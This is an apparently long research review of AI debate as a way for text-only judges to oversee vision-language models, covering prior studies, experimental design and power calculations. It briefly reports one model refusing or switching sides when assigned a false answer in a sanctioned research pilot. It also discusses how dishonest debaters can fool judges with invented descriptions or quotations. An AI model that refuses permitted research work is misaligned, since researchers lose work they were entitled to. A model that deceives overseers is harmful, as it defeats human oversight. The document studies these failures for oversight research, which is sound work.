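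*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* replaced the human debaters with language models and tested both human and model judges:

| Judge | Question only | Consultancy | Debate | Whole story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | 89% or more |
| Model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 93% |

The figure for people who had the whole story comes from an earlier study and is probably too low, because the researchers kept only questions that all of that study's untimed readers had answered correctly. For the model judge, debate closed about 60% of the gap between the blind baseline and the sighted ceiling.

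Debaters could quote the story. Software searched the text for each quotation and marked exact matches as verified and the rest as unverified. The researchers told judges to trust only verified quotations. To see how much verified quotations helped, they also ran debates with arguments but no quotations, and with quotations but no arguments. Model judges were least accurate with arguments alone and most accurate with quotations alone. Arguments helped the debater on the wrong side more than the one on the right.

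The researchers point out that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which its answer is correct, and the judge could not tell. Model judges still sometimes believed unverified quotations, despite the instructions. When human judges got a debate wrong, it was most often because the honest debater had argued weakly, usually by choosing poor quotations.

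### The generator's record in place of the expert

In a study with synthetic pictures, the scene graph would take the place of Cotra's bilingual speakers. The models that see the picture would be in the middle and the text-only judge at the bottom. Researchers can also use the generator's record to score individual claims, not just the final answer.

Cotra's rule about experts applies here to the record instead. Debaters should see the picture but not the scene graph, and the judge should see neither. The experimenter also shouldn't adjust the judge's instructions after looking at the answers to the test questions. This is easy to avoid, because the generator can make separate sets of scenes for practice and testing.

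Bowman and colleagues note that without experts, they could not easily measure the best performance anyone could get out of the model. A scene graph doesn't provide this measurement, so the study still needs a sighted judge.

### Choices that can spoil the comparison

The experimenter must either assign answers to the debaters or let them choose. With assigned answers, a coin flip decides who defends the truth, so the judge can learn only from the debate. If the models choose, the judge can also use their track records. Suppose one model is right on 80% of questions and the other on 60%, and their mistakes are independent. When exactly one of them is right, it is the better model 73% of the time. A judge who knows this could score 73% on those questions without reading the debate, and the experimenter might wrongly credit the debate for that score. Assigning answers, however, makes consultancy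 look bad, because the consultant argues for a wrong answer half the time.

A study can cover all questions or, as Adhikari and Lapata's did, only those on which the models disagree. Suppose two models agree on 800 of 1,000 questions and are right on 720 of those. On the other 200, exactly one model is right, the better model on 110 and the weaker one on 90. If the judge picks the right side in 150 of these disputes, accuracy on disputed questions rises from the better model's 55% to 75%. Over all 1,000 questions, it rises from 83% to 87%. The same decisions by the judge therefore look much more impressive when a study reports only the disputed questions, where the gain is 20 points rather than 4.

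Each protocol should also give the judge the same amount of material. In the hidden-story experiments, GPT-4-Turbo favoured longer arguments, so the researchers limited every transcript to 900 words, with 300 words per argument for consultants and 150 for debaters. If debaters can reveal verified facts, a consultant should be able to reveal as many facts as the two debaters combined. The protocols will still differ in who chooses the facts, which is part of what the study tests.

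Human judges are slower and more expensive than models, and their judgements took over a thousand hours in those experiments, but they did better. They tended to be underconfident, while model judges were overconfident. Some models also preferred the answer in a particular position, first or second, regardless of the arguments. To correct for this, the researchers ran each model judge twice on the same debate, with the order of the debaters swapped. A text-only model is the obvious choice if the study is about automated oversight, but its results may not apply to a blind person using a description app.

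The hardest requirement is that debaters can argue convincingly for a false answer. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes a project that failed because its debaters could not do this. People who could not program had to decide which of two outputs a piece of code would produce. They read either a debate between two models or the arguments of a consultant defending a randomly assigned answer. The project ran two pilots, each with ten debates and ten consultancies.

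In the first pilot, judges were right in all ten consultancies and eight of the debates. GPT-4-Turbo lied unconvincingly. For example, one function counted the sentences in "Hello world" that began with "I", and the consultant had to defend the wrong answer, 1. When the judge pressed for a justification, the consultant appealed to the function's "abstract" and "metaphorical" meaning. For the second pilot, the team switched to harder questions and to Claude 3 Opus, which refused to argue if the instructions hinted at misleading anyone. It often refused or changed sides on easy questions. It argued for false answers more readily when the questions were harder, but the debater with the right answer also made more mistakes. Judges in this pilot were right in nine of ten consultancies and eight of ten debates.

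The postmortem argues that the study needed models capable of fooling people, and the high accuracy in consultancy shows that it didn't have them. It does not treat these results as evidence against debate. Ten verdicts per condition are far too few for that, and both wrong debate verdicts in the first pilot were about the same question.

Consultancy can therefore serve as a preliminary test. If the judge can't see the picture and the consultant is equally convincing on either side, the judge should be right about half the time. A score of 90% would mean that the judge can usually tell when a consultant is arguing for the wrong answer, and a debate study with the same models would mostly measure how poorly they lie. The hidden-story researchers had a similar problem with debaters who conceded when they had the wrong answer, and reduced it by choosing the most plausible wrong answer for each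 question.

Another solution would be to use the scene generator to change one object, render a second picture, and show it to the debater assigned the wrong answer. That debater could then defend the answer sincerely and in detail. The NYU team tried something similar by giving the wrong side a doctored record of the code's execution, which seemed to help only a little. An altered picture might work better because the debater would have nothing to hide, but the study would then be about honest mistakes instead of lies.

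### One debate, claim by claim

Here again is the scene with five objects, numbered from left to right:

```
1  large  red    metal   cube
2  small  blue   rubber  sphere
3  small  red    rubber  cylinder
4  large  green  metal   sphere
5  small  blue   metal   cube
```

The judge has to answer the question "How many metal things are left of the green sphere?" with either 1 or 2. The first debater, which has to defend 1, writes that a red cube, a blue sphere and a red cylinder are left of the green sphere, and that only the cube is metal. The second debater, which has to defend 2, lists the same three objects and agrees that the cube is metal and the cylinder is rubber, but claims that the blue sphere is also metal.

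The judge can infer from this that the debaters disagree only about whether the blue sphere is metal. They agree on which objects are to the left and on the material of two of them. Each answer follows from its debater's claims, so neither debater has miscounted.

The judge can't infer whether the blue sphere is metal or rubber, because CLEVR gives each object a random material and both are equally likely. Questions don't help much. If the judge asks how many metal objects are in the scene, the first debater can truthfully say three and the second can say four, and both replies fit what the debaters said before. No consistency check could expose the lie, because the generator could have produced a scene in which everything the second debater says is true. Asking what the sphere's shiny surface reflects might catch a careless liar, but a careful one can invent a reflection.

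So if the debaters are equally convincing, the judge is left with a 50% chance of being right. The experimenter, on the other hand, can check each claim:

| Claim | Debater | Scene graph | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three things are left of the green sphere | Both | Objects 1, 2 and 3 | True |
| The red cube is metal | Both | Metal | True |
| The red cylinder is rubber | Both | Rubber | True |
| The blue sphere is rubber | First | Rubber | True |
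| The blue sphere is metal | Second | Rubber | False |
| The blue sphere reflects the cube | Second | No entry | Unknown |

A judge who picks 1 because the first debater "sounded more careful" gets this debate right, but would probably do no better than chance over many such debates.

True claims can mislead too. The second debater could have written that the scene contains a small blue metal object. This is true of object 5, the cube on the far right, but a judge might think it describes the sphere. So the experimenter has to check both whether a claim is true and whether it supports the debater's answer.

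Suppose each debater can ask for one verified fact from the scene graph, the counterpart of a verified quotation. The first debater asks for the blue sphere's material, and the judge learns that it is rubber, which settles the dispute. A judge with only a consultant would need far more facts to confirm that the answer is 1. The judge would have to know whether each of the four other objects is left of the green sphere, what the three on the left are made of, and that the scene contains nothing else. A consultant who defended 2 could also use its requests to show that the cube is metal and never mention the blue sphere.

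Debate reduces the number of facts the judge has to check because the debaters agree on the rest. This works only if what they agree on is true. If both had overlooked a metal object hidden behind the cube, the judge would accept a wrong count after checking one correct fact.

### How many questions the study needs

Suppose judges are right 70% of the time with consultancy and 75% with debate. How many questions does a study need to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, if it allows the usual 5% chance of a false alarm? When each protocol has its own separate set of questions, the answer for each set is

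$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.70 \times 0.30 + 0.75 \times 0.25)}{(0.75-0.70)^2} \approx 1{,}250.$$

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the bell-curve values for the 5% significance level and 80% power. The rest of the numerator measures how much the two accuracies vary by chance. Detecting a larger difference, 70% versus 80% accuracy, would take about 290 questions per protocol.

Testing both protocols on the same questions greatly reduces the number of questions needed, because some questions are easy or hard under either protocol. If exactly one protocol leads to the right verdict on 20% of questions, about 625 questions are enough to detect the five-point difference.

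Other design choices increase the number of questions needed. If the study covers only disagreements and the models disagree on one question in five, it needs 6,250 questions to get 1,250 disputes. Questions about the same scene also provide less information than questions about different scenes, since one hidden object can spoil them all. With five questions per scene and a correlation of 0.1 between verdicts on the same scene, the study would need 1,750 questions per protocol instead of 1,250. Generating a new scene for each question is simpler.

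None of this is a problem for model judges. Human judges would need roughly 400 hours to give 2,500 verdicts at the pace of the hidden-story experiments, so a study with them may be able to detect only larger differences.

### When the judge lacks skill instead of information

Elasky and colleagues ran debates in which the judges could see the whole problem and the stronger model's answer to it. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. Hidden test cases or the exact solution served as the answer key.

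In consultancy, the stronger model defended its own answer. In debate, a second copy of that model acted as a critic, which could agree or disagree with the answer. Neither setup required a model to argue for a claim it judged false. The researchers measured the judge's performance with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to identifying right answers and identifying wrong ones. They also reviewed a sample of correct verdicts to see how often the judge had done its own checking.

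| Stronger model and judge | Task | Gain from debate (points) | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

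Debate helped the first three judges, mainly by making them better at identifying wrong answers. It made no detectable difference to the other two, which did less checking of their own once a critic was involved. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) describes an example of each outcome. In one programming problem, a solution accepted impossible inputs. The critic pointed out the mathematical limit that the solution had missed and gave a small failing case, and the judge worked through the case and changed its verdict. In another, the critic correctly noted that a program failed when the input was zero. The judge dismissed the objection after writing out a table that looked like a check but included a special rule for zero that the program did not have.

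The researchers conclude that debate helps if the critic is better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checks what the critic says. Both conditions held for the first three pairs and both failed for the last two, so the study can't show whether either alone would be enough. The size of the gains is also uncertain. With simpler judge instructions, the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points, mostly because consultancy improved.

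Hiding the input makes the first condition easy to meet, because a critic who can see the picture will almost always do better than a judge who can only guess. The second condition is much harder to meet, because the judge can't check a claim such as "the blue sphere is rubber". High accuracy with honest critics wouldn't show that the judge can resist a dishonest one, which is a reason to include debates where a critic is assigned a false answer and to give the judge some verified facts.

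Elasky and colleagues' judges performed about as well without rebuttals, when they saw only the answer and the critic's opening statement. For the pairs that benefited from debate, 94–99% of verdicts did not change. More rounds did not help model judges in the hidden-story debates either. A hidden-picture study should therefore include a version with only opening statements, to test whether later rounds help enough to justify including them.

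Replacing the judge with a stronger one could help show whether the original judge lacks skill or information. When Elasky and colleagues replaced Qwen3.5-35B with Qwen3.5-122B, macro-F1 rose from 0.69 to 0.81 in consultancy but stayed at about 0.84 in debate, so the gain from debate shrank to 3.3 points. The stronger judge could find many of the errors without a critic. In the hidden-story experiments, stronger judges did better in debates but hardly any better in consultancies, where they still lacked the facts they needed. The two studies also differ in whether consultants chose their answers, so the contrast is only suggestive. An experimenter with a scene generator could test the explanation properly by giving both judges the same debates and consultancies, first without the scene graph and then with it.

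## How well do text-only judges oversee vision-language debaters and consultants?

Adhikari and Lapata (2025), in *Debating for Better Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, had pairs of small vision-language models argue about a picture before a text-only judge. On average, the judge was right more often than any of the debaters. But the judge was a much larger model than the debaters, and the study did not measure how many questions the judge could have answered without their help.

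### How the debates worked

The debaters were four open models with about 7 billion parameters each: Molmo-O, Molmo-D, LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2.5-VL. The judge was a text-only Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, trained to imitate the step-by-step reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 models.

All four debaters first answered 2,374 questions from MME, 847 from MMMU and 540 from MathVista. Each of the six pairs then debated the questions they had answered differently. These were 26–34% of the MME questions, 54–63% of MMMU and 40–60% of MathVista, depending on the pair. The pairs held about 8,700 debates in total.

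Debates had two rounds. In the first, each debater listed what it could see that was relevant to the question and argued for its answer. In the second, the debaters replied to each other. Each debater also gave the judge a general description of the picture. The judge listed all the debaters' observations and scored each from 1 to 3 for relevance, acceptability (whether it made sense and fitted the debater's other observations) and credibility (mainly how detailed it was). It kept the observations with full marks, compared them with the same debater's description, and chose an answer. On multiple-choice questions, it could choose an option that neither debater had defended.

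The instructions tell the judge that debaters can only mention what they observe in the image. Nothing enforces this rule, and because the credibility mark rewards detail, a debater that invents details may benefit.

In one debate, the question was "Is the number of gray cars less than the number of small metallic minivans?" One debater counted two gray cars and one minivan and answered "yes". The other answered "no", arguing that one of the gray "cars" was a tandem bicycle, leaving one car and one minivan. The judge chose "no", partly because the first debater's description of the picture mentioned only clouds and sky. The judge did not point out that the first debater's counts also lead to "no", since two is not less than one.

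This question looks like one from Super-CLEVR, a set of computer-drawn images of vehicles that is modelled on CLEVR and is one of MathVista's sources. So a few of the debates were probably about CLEVR-style scenes, but Adhikari and Lapata do not report these separately or check any claims against scene graphs.

### How much the judge added

The table shows accuracy on the disputed questions only. Each row averages one model's disputes with the other three models. The consultancy figures appear to come from matches in which that model was the consultant and defended its own answer, as it did in the debates.

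| Model | Its own answers | Judge after consultancy | Judge after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 55.0% | 59.9% | 60.5% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 45.2% | 55.3% | 58.6% |
| Molmo-D | 37.7% | 51.7% | 58.7% |
| Molmo-O | 30.7% | 46.5% | 59.3% |

Molmo-O was usually the debater in the wrong, which makes its gain of almost 29 points less impressive. Qwen2.5-VL gives a fairer comparison. It was the most accurate of the four models on all three datasets, and accepting its answer in every dispute, without a judge, would have been right 55.0% of the time. Debate raised this to 60.5%. Qwen2.5-VL disagreed with its opponents on about 37% of questions, so the gain over all questions was about two points. For Qwen2.5-VL, debate beat consultancy by only 0.6 points, and the paper gives no margins of error.

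By the same figures, the judge scored about 59%, roughly two fifths of the way from random choice to a perfect choice between the debaters. The four models were right in 42% of their disputes on average, so a judge who picked a side at random would score about 42%. At most one side can be right, so one of the debaters was right in about 84% of disputes, which is the score a perfect judge would get.

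Judging lowered accuracy for some pairs of debaters. When Qwen2.5-VL debated the much weaker Molmo-O on MME, for example, the judge's verdicts were less accurate than Qwen2.5-VL's own answers. The two models' overall MME scores imply that Qwen2.5-VL was right in about 73% of these disputes. A judge who knew the models' track records would have sided with Qwen2.5-VL every time, but this judge did not know them.

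In debates, win rate roughly matched accuracy, except that LLaVA-OneVision won less often on the datasets where it was more accurate. In consultancy, every model except Qwen2.5-VL convinced the judge much more often than it was right. Adhikari and Lapata call such models "deceptive", but the word describes this result and doesn't imply intent, since each consultant was defending the answer it had given.

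### Was a weak judge overseeing stronger models?

Adhikari and Lapata's preprint abstract describes "weaker" models supervising "stronger" ones. The published abstract uses "blind" and "sighted" instead, although the conclusion still describes the judges as weaker. "Blind" is more accurate because the judge could not see the picture but had more than four times as many parameters as each debater and special training in reasoning.

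This matters most for MMMU, where Adhikari and Lapata say that the judge contributed significantly to debates and all four debaters were weak. One MMMU question in their paper asks how many molecules of saccharin can be made from 30 carbon, 25 hydrogen, 12 oxygen, 8 sulphur and 14 nitrogen atoms. A judge that can recall saccharin's formula, C₇H₅NO₃S, can work out without a picture that there is only enough carbon and oxygen for four molecules. If two small models get this wrong and the judge corrects them, the correction comes from the judge's own knowledge of chemistry rather than from the debate.

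The study did not test the judge with only the question and the options, which would have shown how often this happened. The judge could score well on such a test. Without pictures, the models that Yuan and colleagues tested answered about half of MMMU correctly, while the four debaters scored only 38.4–46.8% on its multiple-choice questions with the pictures.

*The Cost of Language* (2026), a study of how text competes with images inside vision-language models, includes a small comparison of how two Gemini models answered 79 multiple-choice questions with and without the image. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 93.7% correctly with the image and 48.1% without it, and the smaller Flash-Lite model answered 81.0% and 44.3% correctly. The researchers warn that the settings differed between the two conditions and that they had selected the questions using the correct answers. Even so, a debate that raised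 a judge's accuracy to 59% would have helped much less if the judge had started at 48% rather than 25%.

The lack of a blind baseline also makes the consultancy results hard to interpret. Almost half of Molmo-O's disputes were over yes/no questions. If the other questions had four options each, random guessing would be right about 37% of the time, compared with 30.7% for Molmo-O. The judge could therefore have been more accurate than Molmo-O by ignoring it and guessing.

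Adhikari and Lapata tested only one judge, which they chose because it followed instructions reliably. Testing a smaller text-only judge as well would help separate the effects of debate from those of the judge's size. If a 7-billion-parameter judge also did better after debate than from the question alone, the result would no longer depend on the judge being the best reasoner of the models involved.

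### More evidence, or better arguments?

Each speaker wrote about 350 to 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) over the two rounds in either protocol, so a judge in a debate read about twice as much argument as a judge in a consultancy. The debate judge also received two descriptions of the picture instead of one. Any advantage of debate may come from having a second speaker describe the picture rather than from the exchange between the speakers.

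*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* used a control for this in its text debates. The judge saw two opposed consultants together in one condition and assessed each separately in another, where the researchers then combined the two assessments. Combining separate assessments raised accuracy by four points over a single consultancy, and showing the consultants together added another three. Adhikari and Lapata did not run an equivalent control for pictures, which would give the judge both models' descriptions and opening arguments, written without knowledge of each other.

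One debate they print gives some reason to doubt that their second round helped. In it, the two Molmo models disagree over whether New Jersey or Georgia has more hospital beds per million people, which a map shows by shading. In the first round, one debater describes Georgia as darker and the other describes New Jersey as darker. In the second round, both reverse their descriptions but keep their answers. Each debater has now described both states as the darker one, so a judge can see that neither is reliable but cannot tell which state is darker.

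### Honest mistakes and shared mistakes

The debaters defended answers they had chosen themselves, and nobody trained them to win. Adhikari and Lapata let them choose because they regard assigned answers as role-playing, and they point out that assigning answers becomes awkward when a question has more than two options. The results therefore show how well a judge can sort out honest mistakes, but not how it would handle a model that knows the right answer and argues against it, or one that training has made better at persuading this particular judge.

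The paper partly acknowledges this. Its limitations section warns that a model can follow the rules of debate and still be "deceiving and plainly wrong", and that an eloquent model can mislead the judge with an invented description. It suggests giving the judge partial access to the image. The paper doesn't measure how often invented descriptions misled the judge.

The published figures also make it possible to estimate how many shared mistakes never reached the judge. On yes/no questions, every dispute adds one mistake to one of the models, and every shared mistake adds one to both. If the two models make $e_1$ and $e_2$ mistakes and disagree on $d$ questions, the number of shared mistakes is

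$$s = \frac{e_1 + e_2 - d}{2}.$$

On MME, Qwen2.5-VL got about 406 questions wrong, LLaVA-OneVision got about 603 wrong, and they disagreed on 625. Assuming every answer was a clear yes or no, they shared about 192 mistakes, or 47% of Qwen2.5-VL's total, and Qwen2.5-VL shared about 52% of its mistakes with Molmo-D and 55% with Molmo-O. If the mistakes had been independent, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision would have shared only about 103.

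So even a perfect judge would have missed about half of the best model's mistakes on MME. Better debating can't fix this, because the models don't debate when they agree on an answer. The researchers could also have sent the judge a random sample of the agreed answers, perhaps with one model assigned to argue against the shared answer. The judge could then have caught shared mistakes, but might also have overturned correct answers. The paper doesn't discuss the mistakes its models share.

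### Training models on the judge's verdicts

Adhikari and Lapata also tested whether the verdicts were useful as training data. The 32-billion-parameter model rewrote each verdict as an explanation, worded "as if you can see the image". The researchers then trained four vision-language models on these explanations, including two that had not debated (LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL). They trained on disputes from two datasets and tested on the third.

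The table gives accuracy in percent, first for all three datasets together and then for MathVista.

| Model | All: before | All: consultancy | All: debate | MathVista: before | MathVista: consultancy | MathVista: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 56.0 | 50.4 | 62.3 | 33.7 | 37.6 | 44.4 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 67.4 | 74.2 | 75.2 | 68.5 | 69.4 | 70.2 |
| Qwen2-VL | 67.1 | 74.0 | 74.6 | 56.7 | 47.6 | 53.0 |
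| Qwen2.5-VL | 73.0 | 75.2 | 77.2 | 70.3 | 58.5 | 71.5 |

Training on debate verdicts raised every model's overall accuracy, by 4.2 to 7.8 points, though MME dominates these averages because it makes up 63% of the questions. Training on consultancy verdicts lowered LLaVA-1.5's overall accuracy and reduced Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on MathVista by almost 12 points. Qwen2-VL did worse on MathVista after either kind of training. These losses are clear exceptions to the paper's claims that the gains were consistent across datasets and that both protocols improved the models.

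The training worked surprisingly well given that about four in ten of the explanations from debates argued for a wrong answer, because the researchers used the verdicts on essentially all disputed questions without checking them against the labels. The models may have learned mainly to reason step by step, by copying explanations from a larger model that did this well. The small difference between debate and consultancy for LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL fits this account, but the large difference for LLaVA-1.5 suggests that the quality of the verdicts also mattered. A useful control would be to have the larger model write explanations from a single description of the picture, with no debate or consultancy.

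The preprint and the published paper also give different figures. The preprint's text reports a 6.3-point gain from debate for LLaVA-OneVision on MMMU, but the scores in its table, 46.4% and 51.1%, differ by 4.7 points. The published paper omits the 6.3 figure, and its new scores give a gain of 3.0 points. On MME, the same model's gain is 7.5 points in the preprint and 10.8 in the published paper. Changes in training explain at least part of these differences. For the preprint's MMMU test, for example, the researchers trained on MathVista alone, because models also trained on MME's yes/no questions tended to ignore the multiple-choice format. For the published version, they trained on both MathVista and MME.

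LLaVA-1.5's scores on the individual datasets are identical in the two versions, although the paper describes different training settings and a different mix of data. The scores may come from the original runs. This matters a good deal for comparing debate with consultancy, because LLaVA-1.5 shows by far the largest difference between them.

### An earlier study in which the judge saw the pictures

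Adhikari and Lapata describe their study as the first on debate in multimodal settings. Kenton and colleagues had included a multimodal task in 2024, but their judge received the images, so the claim holds only for judges who cannot see them.

Kenton and colleagues used 128 MMMU questions, each reduced to the right answer and one wrong answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro played every role because it was the only model in the study that could process images. The judge therefore had the same image and abilities as the debaters. In debate, two copies of the model argued for opposite answers over three rounds. In consultancy, one copy defended the right answer in one run and the wrong answer in another.

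In the main text, Kenton and colleagues report that judges were significantly less accurate after consultancy than under the other protocols. The appendix partly contradicts this, describing the difference between debate and consultancy as significant for the text tasks but not for the multimodal one. Accuracy did not differ significantly (p = 0.11) between debate and direct answering, in which the judge looked at the picture and answered alone. With only 128 questions, the study could easily have missed a difference of several points.

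In another part of the study, a model chose which answer to defend, and it chose correctly on 71% of the multimodal questions. Across the whole study, the judge tended to accept a consultant's choice whether it was right or wrong. When an opponent argued the other side, the judge rejected wrong choices much more often, but it also rejected right ones slightly more often.

The studies put the judge at different disadvantages:

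| | Kenton and colleagues | Adhikari and Lapata |
|---|---|---|
| Does the judge see the picture? | Yes | No |
| Judge's reasoning ability | Same model as the debaters | Larger model, trained for reasoning |
| Answers in the debate | One right, one wrong, both assigned | Each debater's own |
| Debate against consultancy | Debate better, significance unclear | Debate better by 0.6 to 12.8 points |
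| Debate against the judge alone | No significant difference | Not tested |

A debater in Kenton and colleagues' task could help the judge only by pointing out something the judge had overlooked or reasoned about badly. A debater in Adhikari and Lapata's study could also help by reporting what was in the picture. The two studies' results are compatible, because debate had much more room to help a judge who could not see the picture. Neither study tested a weak reasoner overseeing strong reasoners on questions about pictures.

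Kenton and colleagues found a similar pattern in their text tasks. When the debaters had an article that the judge lacked, every judge except the weakest did better with debate than when answering alone. When the judge had the same material as the debaters, debate helped little or not at all, and it made the strongest judge worse. Giving the judge the article worked best. They listed "different modality access" as an idea for future work, and Adhikari and Lapata's blind judge is an example of it.

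### Has anyone repeated the experiment?

No published study up to October 2026 seems to have repeated Adhikari and Lapata's experiment with another text-only judge or with stronger debaters. Several newer papers have similar titles but a different aim. As Elasky and colleagues point out, "debate" can also mean a discussion among models meant to improve their answers, with no weaker overseer. *iMAD* (2025), which uses debate this way, gives its judge the image along with the arguments. *Seeing Before Agreeing* (2026) instructs its judge to read the image itself and treat the debate only as "auxiliary evidence".

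The debaters in the original study are old and small models by current standards. A current model would make fewer mistakes on these questions, so there would be fewer disputes. Its descriptions would probably be more accurate, but also more convincing when they were wrong. We don't know whether these changes would help or hurt a text-only judge.

### People who judge answers without seeing the picture

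The evidence about people is better, although it doesn't come from debates. In *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025), participants judged whether a model's answer about a hidden picture was right. They saw the question, the answer and the model's explanation, and could reply "correct", "incorrect" or "unsure". This resembles a consultancy in which the model chooses its own answer and the judge can't ask questions.

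In one example, a model answers "noon" to a question about the time of day in a photograph. It mentions a clock on a building and shadows that suggest the sun is at its peak. The correct answer is "afternoon". The explanation sounds reasonable to someone who can't see the photograph, but it never gives the time on the clock, and the detail about the shadows is wrong.

He and colleagues tried to expose such faults with two scores. *Visual fidelity* measures whether the details in the explanation are really in the picture. One model turns the explanation into yes/no questions such as "Is there a clock on the building?", and another model, which can see the picture, answers them. The score is the share of "yes" answers. *Contrastiveness* measures whether the explanation rules out the other options. A text model estimates how strongly the explanation supports each option, with the answers themselves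 blanked out, and the score is

$$\text{contrastiveness} = \frac{\text{support for the chosen answer}}{\text{total support for all the options}}.$$

In the clock example, visual fidelity is 0.50. The explanation supports "noon" with probability 0.98 but also supports "afternoon" with probability 0.72, so contrastiveness is only 0.57.

Each version of the study had 30 participants per dataset, who gave 300 judgements on 100 questions. On A-OKVQA, a set of questions that require general knowledge, showing people the product of the two scores raised their accuracy by 11.1 percentage points compared with showing the explanation alone. Their rate of believing wrong answers fell by 15.4 points, and their rate of rejecting right ones by 5.3. Random scores did not bring this improvement, so people were not just being more careful because they saw a number. People did about as well when the same number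 appeared under a general label such as "AI confidence".

The accuracy figures exclude "unsure" replies, so they cover only the cases in which participants decided. Participants were recruited from an online platform and could not see the photographs, and He and colleagues call for extensive testing with blind and low-vision people.

The improvement depends on a model that looks at the picture for the participant. By default this was GPT-4o, which was also one of the three models He and colleagues scored. If the checking model misreads a picture the same way the answering model does, it will confirm the mistake, much as two debaters do when they agree on a wrong answer. Two smaller checking models gave similar results overall, which suggests that the results don't depend much on the choice of checker, but all the checkers could still share some mistakes.

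The scores were also least informative on VizWiz, where they would be most useful, since it consists of questions that blind people asked about their own photographs. Averaged over the three models, the combined score was 0.30 higher for right answers than for wrong ones on A-OKVQA, but only 0.06 higher on VizWiz. GPT-4o's wrong answers on VizWiz scored slightly higher than its right ones. He and colleagues attribute this mainly to strict labels that marked valid answers as wrong. Participants still did better on VizWiz with the scores, but the paper gives no exact figure for the improvement.

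No study seems to have asked people to judge debates between vision-language models about a picture the judges cannot see. People judge more accurately after debate than after consultancy when the hidden input is a story. Michael and colleagues measured 84% accuracy after debate and 74% after consultancy, but their debaters could show the judge verified quotations. Results from model judges are a poor substitute for a study with people because the two can respond differently to the same kind of debate, as the title of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* indicates.

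## What changes when the judge is shown part of the image?

A judge who sees part of the image can check some of the debaters' claims directly. Suppose two debaters disagree about whether the mug next to the kettle is red or blue. A small patch of the image from the side of the mug settles the dispute, but a patch from a red tea towel could mislead a judge who thinks it shows the mug.

Partial evidence can therefore be fake, or real but misleading. Software can prevent fakes by copying the patch straight from the image file, but it can't stop a debater from choosing the tea towel. An experimenter has to decide how much the judge sees, who picks it, and who guarantees it is genuine.

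| What the judge receives | Who chooses it | What the judge can rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and the answers | Nobody | General knowledge |
| A description | The models being overseen | Nothing, unless somebody else checks it |
| A pointer, such as a rectangle on a blank page | The models | Where a claim applies, but not whether it is true |
| A few pixels or cells | The models, or chance | Each piece is genuine if software copies it |
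| A crop | The models, chance or a separate program | The same, with more of the surroundings |
| A blurred or shrunken image | The experimenter | The overall layout, but not small details |
| The whole image | Nobody has to choose | Everything in it |

Adhikari and Lapata's judge had only the debaters' descriptions. The best evidence about showing a judge pixels or cells comes from games with very small images, in which the judge is an image classifier instead of a language model.

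### Debates in which every statement is a pixel

Irving and colleagues tested such a game on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. Two debaters see a digit and each names a label, one right and one wrong. They then take turns revealing one pixel at a time until the judge has four or six. They can't lie about a pixel and may only reveal pixels that are part of the pen stroke. The judge is a small neural network that gives each of the ten digits a score, and the debater whose label scores higher wins.

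The researchers trained the judge on randomly picked pixels and then left it unchanged. The debaters needed no training because a search program played both sides. Before each move, the program tried 10,000 continuations and checked how the judge would respond to them.

| Pixels shown | Random pixels | Debate, liar can change its story | Debate, liar commits to one label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
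| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The random-pixel results of 48.2% and 59.4% are suitable baselines for debate, even though the judge chooses among ten digits when shown random pixels and between only two in a debate. The researchers played a debate for each of the nine possible wrong labels and counted an image as a success only if the honest debater won all nine. If all nine debates had revealed the same random pixels, the honest debater would have won them all exactly when the right digit had the highest of the judge's ten scores.

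Making the liar commit to a label accounts for about two thirds of the improvement with four pixels and half of it with six. A liar who has to defend "9" throughout needs pixels that suit a 9, and the honest debater knows which lie to refute. The honest debater also did about three points better when it moved second and could respond to the liar's last pixel.

Most of the successful lies were claims that another digit was an 8 or a 9. A 5, for example, is easy to present as an 8 because most of its strokes also fit an 8. The honest debater could have refuted this by revealing an empty spot where an 8 would have a stroke, but the rules didn't allow debaters to reveal empty pixels. A game about scenes of coloured blocks would have the same weakness if debaters could reveal objects but couldn't show that a place was empty.

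The experiment had no consultancy condition, so it can't show how much the second debater mattered. A single agent picking all the pixels might also have beaten random selection, simply because well-chosen pixels are more informative.

Irving and colleagues also built a website where people could play a version with words. Two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog, and the judge sees a blank page. The players argue, draw rectangles on the page to show which part of the photograph they mean, and can each reveal only one pixel.

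Revealing one pixel can help the judge assess claims about many others. Suppose an honest player says that the centre of a small rectangle is a cat's green eye. The liar has to explain the green some other way, perhaps as a blade of grass in front of a dog. The honest player replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Eventually, they disagree about the colour of one pixel, and the honest player reveals it. If a player states a pixel's colour and the opponent doesn't reveal that pixel to refute it, the judge can treat the statement as conceded.

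The researchers played this game only informally and left a proper test to future work. They found it extremely difficult to lie to the judge. The rules would suit a text-only judge, because software could report the colour of the revealed pixel in words. According to *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), Kovařík followed up the MNIST experiment that year by using debate to train an image classifier.

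### Consultancy against a frozen judge

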